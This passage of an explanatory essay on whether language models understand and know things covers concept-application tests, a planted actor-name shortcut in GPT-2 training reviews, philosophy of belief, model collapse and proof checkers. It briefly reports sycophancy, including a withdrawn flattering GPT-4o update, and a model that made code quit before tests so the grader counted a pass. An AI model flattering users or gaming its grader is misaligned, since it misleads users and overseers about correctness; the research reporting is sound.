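To see how often this happens, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they asked it to classify examples, generate its own and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to write in that scheme, it chose words that didn't rhyme, and it recognised this afterwards.

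The table gives models' failure rates after they had defined a concept correctly. The last column comes from a separate test, in which each model judged whether its own examples fitted the concept. The researchers scaled the classification and self-contradiction rates so that 1 means no better than guessing. The other two columns give the proportion of wrong answers.

| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing | Self-contradiction |
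|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

The models failed 40% of both the generating and the editing tasks, and got just over a quarter of the classification questions wrong. Models that classified several examples correctly, as well as defining the concept, were only modestly more likely to succeed on later tasks.

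Mancoridis and colleagues attribute the failures partly to incoherence, meaning a model holds conflicting notions of the same concept. The table supports this for GPT-4o, but less clearly for other models. Claude-3.5 was the best at generating examples even though it often contradicted itself. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever contradicted itself but failed more than half of the editing tasks.

They also ran an automatic test, in which a model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded its own answers. Claude correctly said that two people who share great-grandparents but have different grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and answered that they were third cousins. The answer was right, because the two people share great-great-grandparents, but Claude rejected it when grading. Across nine models the failure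 rate was 0.62 on the scaled measure, so about 31% of the gradings were not what they should have been.

The evidence that no person would fail in these ways is weaker than the evidence for the failure rates. Mancoridis and colleagues support the claim with examples of errors that people who understood the concept wouldn't make, rather than with scores from people who took the same tests. One of the classification tasks was to decide whether a Reddit post commits the sunk cost fallacy, and people who can define the fallacy may well disagree about a particular post.

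All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates shouldn't be applied to the leading models of late 2026. Three of the nine were trained to reason before answering, and their results suggest that this training improves consistency more than the ability to apply concepts. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 for self-contradiction but 0.66 on the automatic test. In September 2026 *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* still warned that a model's ability to explain something doesn't reliably indicate that it can do the other things that usually go with understanding it. The gap between explaining and applying must have narrowed considerably in mathematics, because current models solve hard problems that require them to apply definitions, but that doesn't show whether they have become equally reliable with slant rhyme.

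### Right answers from actors' names

A model can also apply a concept successfully for the wrong reasons. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a cue that happens to go with the right answer. In the experiment with GPT-2 and film reviews, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a shortcut to measure its effect. They inserted an actor's name in about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, using one actor only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones.

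They then tested the same new reviews with different names. With the original names, the model classified 77% correctly. When the inserted name matched the verdict, the average rose to 92%. When the name matched the opposite verdict, the average fell to 44%, which is worse than guessing. If the test reviews had followed the same pattern as the doctored training reviews, the shortcut would have raised the model's score, and nobody could have detected the shortcut from the score alone.

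Eshuijs and colleagues looked inside the model and found a few attention components that responded to an actor's name and pushed the model towards a verdict before it had processed the whole review. In their example, a reviewer was excited to see a film starring Morgan Freeman but dozed off immediately, and Freeman's name can influence the verdict more than the dozing off.

The model learned the shortcut even when the names appeared in only 1% of the training reviews, and it then misclassified every test review in which the name was linked to the wrong label. But the experiment used an old, small model and a shortcut that the researchers had planted, so it doesn't show how often current models rely on shortcuts.

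### Reading human patterns into machines

Millière and Rathkopf distinguish performance, which is how well a system does on a task, from competence, which is what it could do under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can pass an exam without knowing the subject, and a very nervous student can fail despite knowing it. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers readily accept that a language model can succeed at a task without competence, but tend to forget that it can also fail despite having it.

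One way to test a model's grammar is to ask it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Another is to compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that the second method often gives better results, because the first also tests whether a model can answer questions about grammar. Another study reported that people beat models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

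A model may also need more computation to answer correctly. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that had to complete a sentence about putting glow sticks in mason jars. The writer needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of internal processing, the model favoured "jars", but after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

Millière and Rathkopf set two conditions to keep this from excusing every failure. The extra demand has to make performance worse, and it has to be independent of the ability the test is meant to measure. Having to answer questions about grammar meets both conditions. GPT-4o's failure with ABAB is harder to excuse, because most people would count being able to write in a rhyme scheme as part of understanding it. Still, GPT-4o recognised afterwards that the words didn't rhyme, so the problem may have been in the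 writing rather than in its grasp of rhyme.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a method can't show real competence unless people use it too. Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't add 36 and 59 the way schools teach, but that is no objection if its method works for other sums. They judge a method by how general and flexible it is.

Van Duijn and colleagues cite the primatologist Frans de Waal's term "anthropodenial", the mistake of overlooking an ability because it doesn't look human. Mancoridis and colleagues also argue against assuming that models' abilities are organised like people's, but they reach a more sceptical view of models. In people, explaining a concept and applying it usually go together, so success at one is good evidence of the other, and failure at one counts against both. If a model can have one ability without the other, a tester has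 to check each separately.

### What a near-perfect score establishes

FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When its Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by the technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores are now too high to distinguish the best models or measure further progress.

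This is strong evidence of ability. A crude cue such as an actor's name can tip a choice between two labels, but it is hard to imagine one that would solve nearly every problem in a difficult and varied set. Memorisation could explain the correct solutions if the problems had appeared in the training text, but not the new results that models have since proved and computers have checked. On an ability-based account, Astra understands a good deal of mathematics.

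On a model-based account, the score is indirect evidence of understanding, though much better evidence than a high score on film reviews. It makes it likely that Astra has general procedures for these problems, but doesn't show what they are. It is also weak evidence of how well Astra would do other tasks, such as explaining a proof to a beginner or noticing that a problem is badly posed. Claiming that Astra understands those parts of mathematics would require testing them too.

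The rapid rise also shows that it is risky to infer a permanent limit from a low score. Anyone who took the 5% score in July 2025 as proof that language models could never do such mathematics was proved wrong within fourteen months. Some may now say that they never meant problem-solving by "understanding". Whether that reply is fair depends on what they would count as understanding instead.

### Philosophers who changed the question

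In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) followed 16 philosophy scholars and students from 2023 to 2025, by which time 12 remained. Each year the participants wrote questions they thought would best distinguish a person's answers from an AI's. Eleven philosophy professors answered one question each, and an OpenAI model answered them all. The participants then marked the answers out of 5, using criteria they had drawn up together, without knowing which were the AI's.

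In 2023, GPT-3.5 averaged 2.85 and the professors 3.45. In 2024, GPT-4 nearly matched them, averaging 3.75 to their 3.82. In 2025, GPT-4.5 averaged 4.35 to their 3.91 and scored higher on all six criteria, including philosophical depth (4.1 to 3.7) and originality (3.8 to 3.6).

In the interviews, one professor dismissed ChatGPT in 2023 as "a sophisticated parrot". By 2025 participants credited AI with formal skill, and one said that it constructed syllogisms and identified fallacies more accurately than some students. But they were also more convinced that it couldn't think philosophically, because it lacked lived experience and never questioned the premises of a problem. One participant challenged an AI's argument about free will and found that it only repeated its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory.

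The marks call for some caution because the study was small, its statistical analysis was still under way according to the preprint, and participants received only 40 yuan a year, so the professors may not have done their best work. But the participants had chosen both the questions and the criteria, so they can't easily dismiss the result as a test of the wrong things.

Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, quotes the published version of the study on how the participating philosophers "sharpened the boundaries" of what they regarded as genuinely philosophical thinking. He suspects both that they were moving the goalposts a little and that their experience with AI made them think harder about what philosophy involves.

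Block's machine shows that the philosophers can consistently accept that an answer reads as original and deny that the model did any original thinking. The machine's pun would seem original to a judge, but the originality is the programmer's. However, Block could say exactly what was wrong with his machine's process, whereas the philosophers inferred a defect in the model from what they took philosophy to require.

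Some of their requirements do refine the criterion. A longer conversation could test whether a model questions premises or changes its argument in response to a good objection, which marking single answers would largely miss. The participants could add these abilities to their marking scheme before the next round and hold the professors to the same standard. Lived experience is different, because no answer could show that a model has it. A philosopher who insists on it is adding a phenomenological requirement, and needs to argue for it separately instead of presenting it as something the model failed to show in the test.

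## Can a model's output count as knowledge?

Most people who know that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia couldn't explain how it became the capital. Knowing a fact requires less than understanding its subject, so a language model might know many facts about subjects it barely understands.

When someone asks a model for the capital of Mongolia and it writes "Ulaanbaatar", we can ask whether the model knows this, whether the text contains the information, and whether the user comes to know it. These questions can have different answers, as they do for a railway timetable. The timetable knows nothing, but it contains the time of the last train, and a passenger who reads it can come to know when that train leaves. Another passenger, who wrongly thinks the timetable is out of date, reads the same information and learns nothing from it. So a model's answers could be a good source of knowledge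 for people even if the model knows nothing.

### What knowledge requires

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers commonly defined knowledge as justified true belief. On this definition, a person S knows a proposition p if and only if

1. p is true,
2. S believes p, and
3. S is justified in believing p.

In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that someone can meet all three conditions by luck. In one of his examples, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job, and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the person who gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job himself, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief is true and justified, but he doesn't know it's true.

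The same thing could happen to a model with a search tool. Suppose a user asks when a certain chemist was born, and the model finds a date in a reliable newspaper's obituary. The obituary is for a different chemist with the same name and birth date. The model's answer is well supported, but it is true only by accident.

Alvin Goldman and others shifted attention from a person's reasons for a belief to the process that produced it. In the simplest form of their view, reliabilism, a true belief is knowledge when a reliable process produced it. The person doesn't have to know how the process works, so a toddler who recognises her mother can know who she is. Reliabilists still have to deal with cases like the obituary, because reading careful newspapers is usually a reliable way to form beliefs.

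Wilfrid Sellars wrote in 1956 that calling a state knowledge places it in "the logical space of reasons", meaning that a knower must be able to justify what they say. A thermometer reliably registers the temperature, and a trainer could teach a parrot to say "red" whenever it sees something red. Neither can say what follows from its report or what would count against it, so on Sellars's view neither knows anything. Reliabilists object that this standard is too high, since toddlers and dogs seem to know things they can't justify.

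### Does a model believe anything?

Many of a model's answers are true, but it is much less clear whether the model believes them. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from the observation that ChatGPT answers questions. They argue that the obvious explanation for its success is that it knows a lot, and that whatever knows things has beliefs. They leave it to sceptics to show that something necessary is missing. But sceptics who think ChatGPT only produces text in the form of an answer won't accept "it answered my question" as a neutral observation.

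In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein check whether models satisfy existing theories of belief. On one theory, interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour. Its desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to succeed. Coding agents, models that can edit files and run programs, are good candidates for having both. An agent breaks a task into steps, writes code, runs tests and changes its plan when a test fails. If it keeps editing the same file, a natural explanation is that it wants the tests to pass and believes the fault is in that file.

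Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the agent's goal comes from a user. This seems a minor problem for the claim that the agent has beliefs, because a nurse who follows a doctor's orders still has beliefs about the dose. They also note that agents start each session afresh, so they don't accumulate beliefs as people do.

Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs. If a slight change in wording changes a model's answer, it is hard to say which answer the model believes. One possible reply is that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes writes things it doesn't believe. They don't settle on either reply, and call for more research into how stable models' outputs are.

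The stability of a model's answers also varies with the subject. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so there is little reason to say it believed any of them. An interpretationist has much better reason to say that a model believes Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia if it gives that answer in every language and however the question is worded, and books flights there when asked to arrange a visit to Mongolia's capital.

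According to the rival theory, representationalism, a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for Texas partly meet this condition, since replacing them changed which capital the model named. But a model also has to represent false claims to write fiction or summarise a bad argument, so a representation may count as a belief only if the model treats it as true in some way. Some researchers say they have found that models internally distinguish truth from falsity, but Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann have argued that those researchers' studies are flawed.

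Some philosophers add that beliefs must be able to change. Murray Shanahan holds that something can have beliefs about the world only if it can update them in response to evidence from the world. Grace Helton argues that people must be able to give up a belief when they get strong evidence against it. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so on this view it seems unable to have beliefs.

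Cappelen and Dever reply with a ChatGPT conversation about a bag of 999 large red marbles and one small blue one. ChatGPT was 99.9% confident that a marble drawn at random was red. When they added that the drawn marble was small, its confidence in red fell to 0%, though it then described the marble as only "very likely" blue. They also point out that many people are too dogmatic to update their beliefs properly. This second reply is weaker, because a dogmatic person may have the ability that Helton requires but fail to use it.

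Goldstein and Levinstein agree that models can learn within a conversation, and suggest that Helton's condition might apply differently to two kinds of belief. Activity in the network during a conversation could count as a belief because it can change in response to evidence, while information stored in the weights might not count because it can't. On this view, a model could believe that the marble is blue, but its stored link between Mongolia and Ulaanbaatar would not be a belief. This is odd, since stored facts are a large part of what people consult models for.

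### Reliable at what?

If models do have beliefs, a reliabilist will ask how often the process that produced an answer gets things right. But we can describe the process in many ways. When a model writes "Ulaanbaatar", we can say it is answering a question, a geography question or a question about an Asian capital, and its success rate may be different for each. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

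Suppose a model gets 99% of common questions right but only 59% of rare ones, and one question in ten is rare. Its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.891 + 0.059 = 0.95.

On 1,000 questions, the model makes 50 mistakes, 9 on the 900 common questions and 41 on the 100 rare ones. A user who trusts an answer to a rare question because "the model is 95% accurate" thinks the chance of error is 5% when it is 41%.

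The model's overall accuracy also depends on who is asking. If r is the share of rare questions, accuracy is 0.99 − 0.40r. The same model would answer 79% of questions correctly for a specialist who asks rare questions half the time, and 63% for one who asks them 90% of the time.

Narrowing the scope helps only up to a point. If it covers only one answer to one question, the success rate is either 0% or 100%, and we can't tell which without already knowing whether the answer is correct. A better scope groups answers that the same mechanism produced. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's addition and its conversion of totals into months need separate ratings, because the conversion sometimes failed when the addition was right. Users can't see these mechanisms, so they have to judge by the question, which can be rarer than it looks. A question about the dose of a common drug, for instance, is rare if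 the patient also has two unusual conditions.

Even a correct answer to a rare question may not be knowledge. In Goldman's example, Henry drives through a district full of fake barns that look real from the road, and happens to look at the only real one. His eyesight is good, but many philosophers say he doesn't know that he is looking at a barn, because he would have believed the same of any of the fakes. The model's 59 correct answers to rare questions are in a similar position if nothing distinguishes them from the 41 wrong ones.

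A model that could tell when it was likely to be wrong would do better. Suppose it declined to answer 50 of the 100 rare questions, of which it would have got 40 wrong and 10 right. It would then get 49 of the remaining 50 right, or 98%. Its answers to rare questions would be nearly as trustworthy as its answers to common ones, but it would leave half of the rare questions unanswered.

### Can a model give its reasons?

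Models easily produce reasons for their claims. When Cappelen and Dever asked ChatGPT whether the Velvet Underground influenced punk, it answered yes and cited the band's abrasive sound, lyrics about taboo subjects and connections with Andy Warhol's circle in New York. Cappelen and Dever regard this as a substantial justification, not just the output of a reliable mechanism.

A model's evidence for a bare fact, such as the capital of Mongolia, is harder to identify. Cappelen and Dever don't think the model learned the fact by being told it in the training text, because it didn't understand English at that stage. They suggest that its evidence is its own tendency to continue text in a certain way. English speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say why, because long exposure to English has trained their sense of grammar. Training might similarly give a model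 something like a sense of what is true.

Cappelen and Dever offer this tentatively, and the comparison has a weakness. English speakers' habits help determine what is grammatical in English, so a speaker's sense of grammar is a good guide to it. But the capital of Mongolia doesn't depend on what anyone tends to write. The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai also came from its tendency to continue text, which was no evidence of when Kalai was born.

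The reasons a model gives may also not be the ones it used, as with Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59. People misreport their reasons too, so this alone doesn't disqualify models. Philosophers who follow Sellars often care more about what people do after giving a reason. According to *We Dislike LLM Output, Not Because of Comprehension*, a blog post from November 2026, saying that someone understands a concept gives them a social standing in which they take on commitments and can be held liable for them. For example, a person who says foxglove is poisonous is expected to object when someone puts it in a salad.

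*From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* (Muhammad, 2026) tests whether a model takes on commitments in this way. Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and treated its answer as a set of commitments. One follow-up pushed the discussion towards morally loaded terms, and another introduced a finding that conflicted with one of the answer's optimistic premises. Claude stayed coherent and could discuss revising its position, but it "does not cleanly own withdrawals". Muhammad concludes that people can use such explanations in their own reasoning, but that models are not yet clear participants in it. The test used a single short answer from one model, so it is more useful as an example of how to look for commitment than as evidence of what models in general can do.

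*Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* describes the stronger claim that no amount of statistical regularity could make a model a participant. A planet conforms to the law of gravity without following it as a rule, and on this view a model conforms to patterns of good inference in the same way. But critics need to say what would count as following a rule. If it means accepting justified corrections and withdrawing whatever depended on the mistake, researchers can test for it. If it means being liable for mistakes, it depends partly on laws and institutions, so better training won't be enough.

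*Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists three things that models' outputs lack: reflective regulation, resistance to revision and normative commitment. A model that abandons a correct answer as soon as a user objects lacks resistance to revision. Some models give in more easily than others, so it seems that developers can reduce this fault.

In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) gives models a more limited role. Hila argues that they reliably pass on information people have already justified, but that only someone who grasps the reasons for a claim can produce new knowledge. Models have since proved mathematical results that nobody had justified in advance, so they now do more than pass on what people have established. Hila's worry about users still applies. If a pharmacist accepts a model's answers because they are usually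 right, and stops asking why, one fewer person can explain the answers or notice when they are wrong. Hila allows people to rely on claims they can't justify themselves, but only if they consistently evaluate how reliable the source is.

### The argument from practice

In 1785 the English doctor William Withering published an account of treating patients with foxglove, the plant that later gave us the heart drug digoxin. Too much foxglove is dangerous, and his early doses were too strong. By watching how patients reacted, he learned to give less and when to stop. His account was worth believing because it came from years of trial and correction.

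Some philosophers conclude from examples like this that a model's output can't be knowledge. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A claim becomes knowledge when people act on it and the results correct it.
2. A language model learned from the written record of what people did, and took no part in doing it.
3. So the results of action have not corrected the model's claims.
4. So the model's output is not knowledge.

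Goddu, Noë and Thompson make a similar argument in *LLMs don't know anything*. They imagine someone watching lights on a wall turn green, yellow and red, repeatedly. The watcher can predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside is producing the pattern, or what would stop it. Goddu and colleagues hold that people learn what it means to make something happen through goal-directed action, and that no amount of prediction can replace this. They also deny that models are agents. In their view, a model is a tool that people use for their own purposes, like a map, which doesn't know the way home.

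The lights are a poor comparison for a model's training text because the text includes reports of what happened when people intervened. An engineer might write that the colours on the wall disappeared when she cut the power to the traffic light. Someone who only read her report could learn what the intervention does without intervening themselves.

The first premise owes much to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. In 1878 Peirce proposed that we make an idea clear by working out its practical effects. To call something hard is to say that many other substances won't scratch it. He thought that in inquiry, experience unsettles people's beliefs and they revise them until they hold up. But he also thought of inquiry as the work of a community, in which no one has to carry out every test. This makes it harder to get from the first premise to the conclusion, because a model could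 use tests that others had done.

Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, emphasised skills that nobody can fully write down. A learner driver may change gear at a speed given by an instructor, whereas an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine and the slope of the road. Dreyfus used such examples against the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that followed rules collected from specialists. Part of this criticism does not apply to language models, because they learn from examples. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI applies the rest to current models, arguing that they do no better on a user's own task than the user's written instructions allow, unless a later model is trained on that task.

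Other versions of the argument depend on what a system has at stake. The philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". Ishita (2026), in *The Ontic-Epistemic Distinction*, develops a similar idea from Evan Thompson's work on living things. Sugar matters to a bacterium because it needs food to survive, and it may die if it mistakes poison for food. Ishita argues that a false statement has no such consequence for a model and leads only to a "gradient update", an adjustment of its weights.

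This contrast is less sharp than it looks. A bacterium that dies of poison learns nothing from it. Bacteria swim towards sugar because those that did so left more descendants, and gradient updates similarly strengthen whatever tendencies produce better answers. Ishita's description also fits only training, because a mistake made afterwards normally leads to no update. And people know many things they have no stake in, such as, for most people, the capital of Mongolia.

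*We Dislike LLM Output, Not Because of Comprehension* (2026) accepts that models have nothing at stake and focuses instead on the people who operate them. Doctors have long prescribed drugs without fully understanding how they work. Patients can still rely on these drugs because they are tested in trials, and because manufacturers and doctors are accountable for the harm the drugs cause. If this is right, a claim can be trustworthy because someone other than the system that produced it has something at stake.

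### Knowing by hearsay

The argument from practice leaves it unclear who has to do the testing. Most pharmacists who know the right dose of digoxin learned it from a reference book and have never worked out a dose as Withering did. If people had to test a claim themselves to know it, hardly anyone would know that the Earth goes round the Sun. So the first premise is plausible only if it means that someone must have tested the claim. But then step 3 doesn't follow, because people have tested many of the claims that models repeat.

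Cappelen and Dever argue that being told something is a way of encountering facts. A model depends on text that people wrote for its contact with the world, they say, just as people depend on their sense organs. One objection is that people can check what they hear by looking, whereas a text-only model can only collect more hearsay. Cappelen and Dever reply that more testimony can settle doubts about earlier testimony, and that someone determined to doubt can doubt their eyes as well.

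More testimony helps only if it is independent. If fifty websites copied a wrong date from the same page, together they provide no more evidence than that page. Peirce compared good reasoning to a cable made strong by many slender fibres, but copied testimony adds no new fibres. A model with a search tool can look for independent sources, and one with a camera can sometimes observe the thing directly.

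Another difference between a model and the pharmacist is that the pharmacist chose a reference book because its publisher has a good record. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next word correctly, whether a quack or a pharmacist wrote it, so any preference for the pharmacist's claims when giving advice has to come from elsewhere, such as the way the user asks or the later stages of training. A model can therefore get a great deal of knowledge from hearsay, but only if something makes it select reliable hearsay.

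### What the written record carries

Written records often contain corrections as well as claims. Withering described his failures and his successes, so his readers could learn from patients they had never met. A model trained on his book and on two centuries of later research has access to corrections that no living doctor took part in. Modern cardiologists depend on the same record.

The record is patchier than this example suggests. Many writers leave out their failures, and experts can't put everything they do into words, as Dreyfus stressed. Old mistakes also stay in print. If a thousand texts recommend a treatment and ten later ones report that it does harm, a model has to learn that the ten matter more.

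The record also can't directly support a claim that nobody has made before. If a model works out a dose for a patient with an unusual combination of conditions, the answer may follow from well-tested facts or may only sound as if it does. *Sense, Nonsense, and the Hadamard Paradox* argues that pattern recognition without contact with the world can't produce its own criteria for truth. This objection is stronger for new claims than for old ones, because people have already judged much of the record by their own criteria.

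The argument from practice is therefore more convincing when limited to output that repeats tested claims or soundly follows from them. Earlier testing can support that output, but someone or something still has to test any claims that go further.

### When models learn from other models' text

The written record changes as models add to it. If people publish untested output and developers train new models on it, those models learn from text further removed from anyone's practical experience. A simple calculation shows that rare facts are lost first.

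Suppose one sentence in 1,000 states a rare fact. A model that has learned this proportion perfectly writes 1,000 sentences, and its successor learns only from those. The chance that none of them states the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once the fact is missing, no later model can recover it. If every model writes 1,000 sentences for the next one, the chance that the fact has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds and 73% after five. Chance alone can remove the fact, even if no model makes a mistake.

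Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this kind of decline in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on encyclopedia articles, then trained each successor on its predecessor's output. When given a passage about medieval church building, the ninth-generation model continued it with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. The decline was much smaller when a tenth of the original text stayed in the training data at each stage. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that developers can avoid the collapse by adding generated text to the original text instead of replacing the original.

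Checking the generated text also helps. If a program runs a model's code and keeps only what works, the next model learns from code that has passed a test. The danger comes from text that nobody has checked against anything except other models' output. More of it on the web would make the written record a poorer substitute for practice.

### Learning from consequences

The second premise of the argument from practice, that models learn only from a written record, is out of date. Post-training adds a feedback loop, in which the results of acting on a claim correct the claim or its source. How much the loop corrects depends on where the results come from.

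People's ratings of a model's answers correct only the faults they notice, such as an unclear explanation, a rude tone or an obvious error. A cardiologist may notice a dangerous dose, but most raters won't. Raters may also prefer answers that agree with them. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed their mistaken view to a correct one. Models trained to predict people's preferences did the same. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The model had learned from the consequences of its answers, but those consequences depended on whether users approved of the answers rather than whether they were correct.

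Automatic grading does not reward flattery, and models have learned a great deal about mathematics and programming from it. It fails when a model finds a way to pass the test without doing the task. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model in training had learned to make its code quit before the tests could run, which the grader counted as a pass. Developers can close such loopholes one at a time by improving the grader. But many questions have no automatic grader. For example, no program can immediately determine whether a new treatment will help a patient.

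Agents with tools come closest to the learning by doing that Goddu and colleagues describe. A coding agent changes a line, sees a test fail and tries something else, and so learns something about the program that may not appear in any text. Goddu and colleagues could still object that the agent is performing a user's task and not its own. That is an objection to calling it an agent, but the failed test still corrects its mistake.

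The main weakness of this loop is that an agent learns only from results its tools can detect before the session ends. It can find out that a program crashes, but not that a clerk using it three weeks later finds it baffling. Withering could see a patient's reaction because he was at the bedside and could come back the next day. A model that recommends a dose usually can't find out what happened unless somebody reports back.

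### Correcting the source and correcting the sentence

Feedback during training corrects the source of a model's claims, because it changes the weights that produce later answers. Cappelen and Dever describe a speaker who puts sentences together using rough shortcuts and is corrected by a linguist. They argue that the speaker is following the rules of grammar, even though the rules are in the linguist's head, because the corrections have shaped the shortcuts. In the same way, reliable graders can shape a model so that it keeps giving good answers after the grading ends.

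But such a speaker can still make a slip when the linguist isn't there. Training can make a model good at calculating doses, but that doesn't mean anyone has checked the dose it just wrote for a particular patient. Hospitals treat training and checking as separate safeguards, so they hire trained pharmacists and also have a second person check high-risk prescriptions.

For a reliabilist, if a model has beliefs and training has made it highly reliable on the relevant kind of question, its true answers can be knowledge even though nobody has checked them individually. But good training on common drug doses is little evidence that a model is reliable about rare combinations of medical conditions. Someone who thinks each claim must itself be tested against results will require more, at least when the claim is new.

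A model can get feedback on what it is writing by running code, searching for a source or using a proof checker, which verifies every step of a formal proof. The user can also provide feedback. If a doctor tells a model that the patient's pulse has dropped dangerously since the first dose, the model can revise its advice within the conversation. But its weights stay the same, so the next doctor who asks the same question may get the original advice unless the developer later uses that conversation in training or the system saves the correction where other conversations can reach it.

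## If a machine has checked the output, is understanding still missing?

A model that writes a formal proof can have it checked almost at once, whereas a model that recommends a dose usually gets no feedback on what happened to the patient. In late 2026 AI models solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. For some of the most important problems, a proof checker had confirmed every step of the solution before any person had followed the argument. Mathematicians began studying these proofs anyway, and what they were looking for helps show what understanding adds to knowing that a result is true.

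### What a proof checker does

Mathematicians normally write proofs in a mixture of ordinary language and symbols, and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. A proof checker allows no gaps. Someone writes both the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and the program confirms that every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier steps. In the proof checker Lean, the theorem that two even numbers add up to an even number can look like this:

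```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

Everything before ":=" is the statement, which is that if two natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) a and b are even, their sum is even. "Even" means equal to some natural number added to itself. The proof takes numbers m and n such that a = m + m and b = n + n, then uses m + n as the number that gives a + b when added to itself. A routine called omega does the remaining arithmetic. Lean would reject a similar proof that two odd numbers have an odd sum, because the last step would fail.

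Lean breaks each proof into elementary steps and passes them to a small core program, the kernel. The check is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, and however many failed attempts came before it. If the kernel accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the axioms, unless the kernel has a bug. Lean can also list the axioms that a proof uses, so a reader can see whether its author has assumed the hard part as an axiom.

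The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. For example, Lean accepts a proof that 3 − 5 + 5 = 5, because its subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A bad definition can do more damage. If someone defined "even" in a way that no number could satisfy, the theorem above would still be provable, but it wouldn't apply to any number. People therefore have to read the statement and all the definitions behind it. They don't have to read the proof, and Lean's acceptance isn't evidence that they could follow it.

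Most checks on a model's work give less assurance than a proof checker does. Developers usually check a program by running it on examples. A program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year passes tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024, but wrongly counts 2100 as a leap year. A proof checker could rule out such errors for every year, but only after somebody had stated the correct rule formally.

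Checking a citation establishes even less. A program can confirm that the cited paper exists, and a reader can confirm that it contains the claim, but the claim may still be false or irrelevant to the argument. No fixed rule determines whether a passage supports a conclusion, so whoever checks this has to understand both.

### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians argued about proofs that nobody could follow long before language models existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of regions, which a computer checked.

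Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and see that it is right. Nobody could do that with the computer's part of the proof of the four color theorem, so he concluded that mathematicians knew the theorem partly by experiment, much as physicists know things. Paul Teller replied that surveying a proof is how people check it, not part of what makes it a proof. If Teller is right, a better method of checking can replace surveying. In 2005 Georges Gonthier put the whole proof through a proof checker called Coq. Mathematicians then had to trust one general-purpose program instead of code written for this problem. Tymoczko could still point out that their trust in the program rests on experience with computers.

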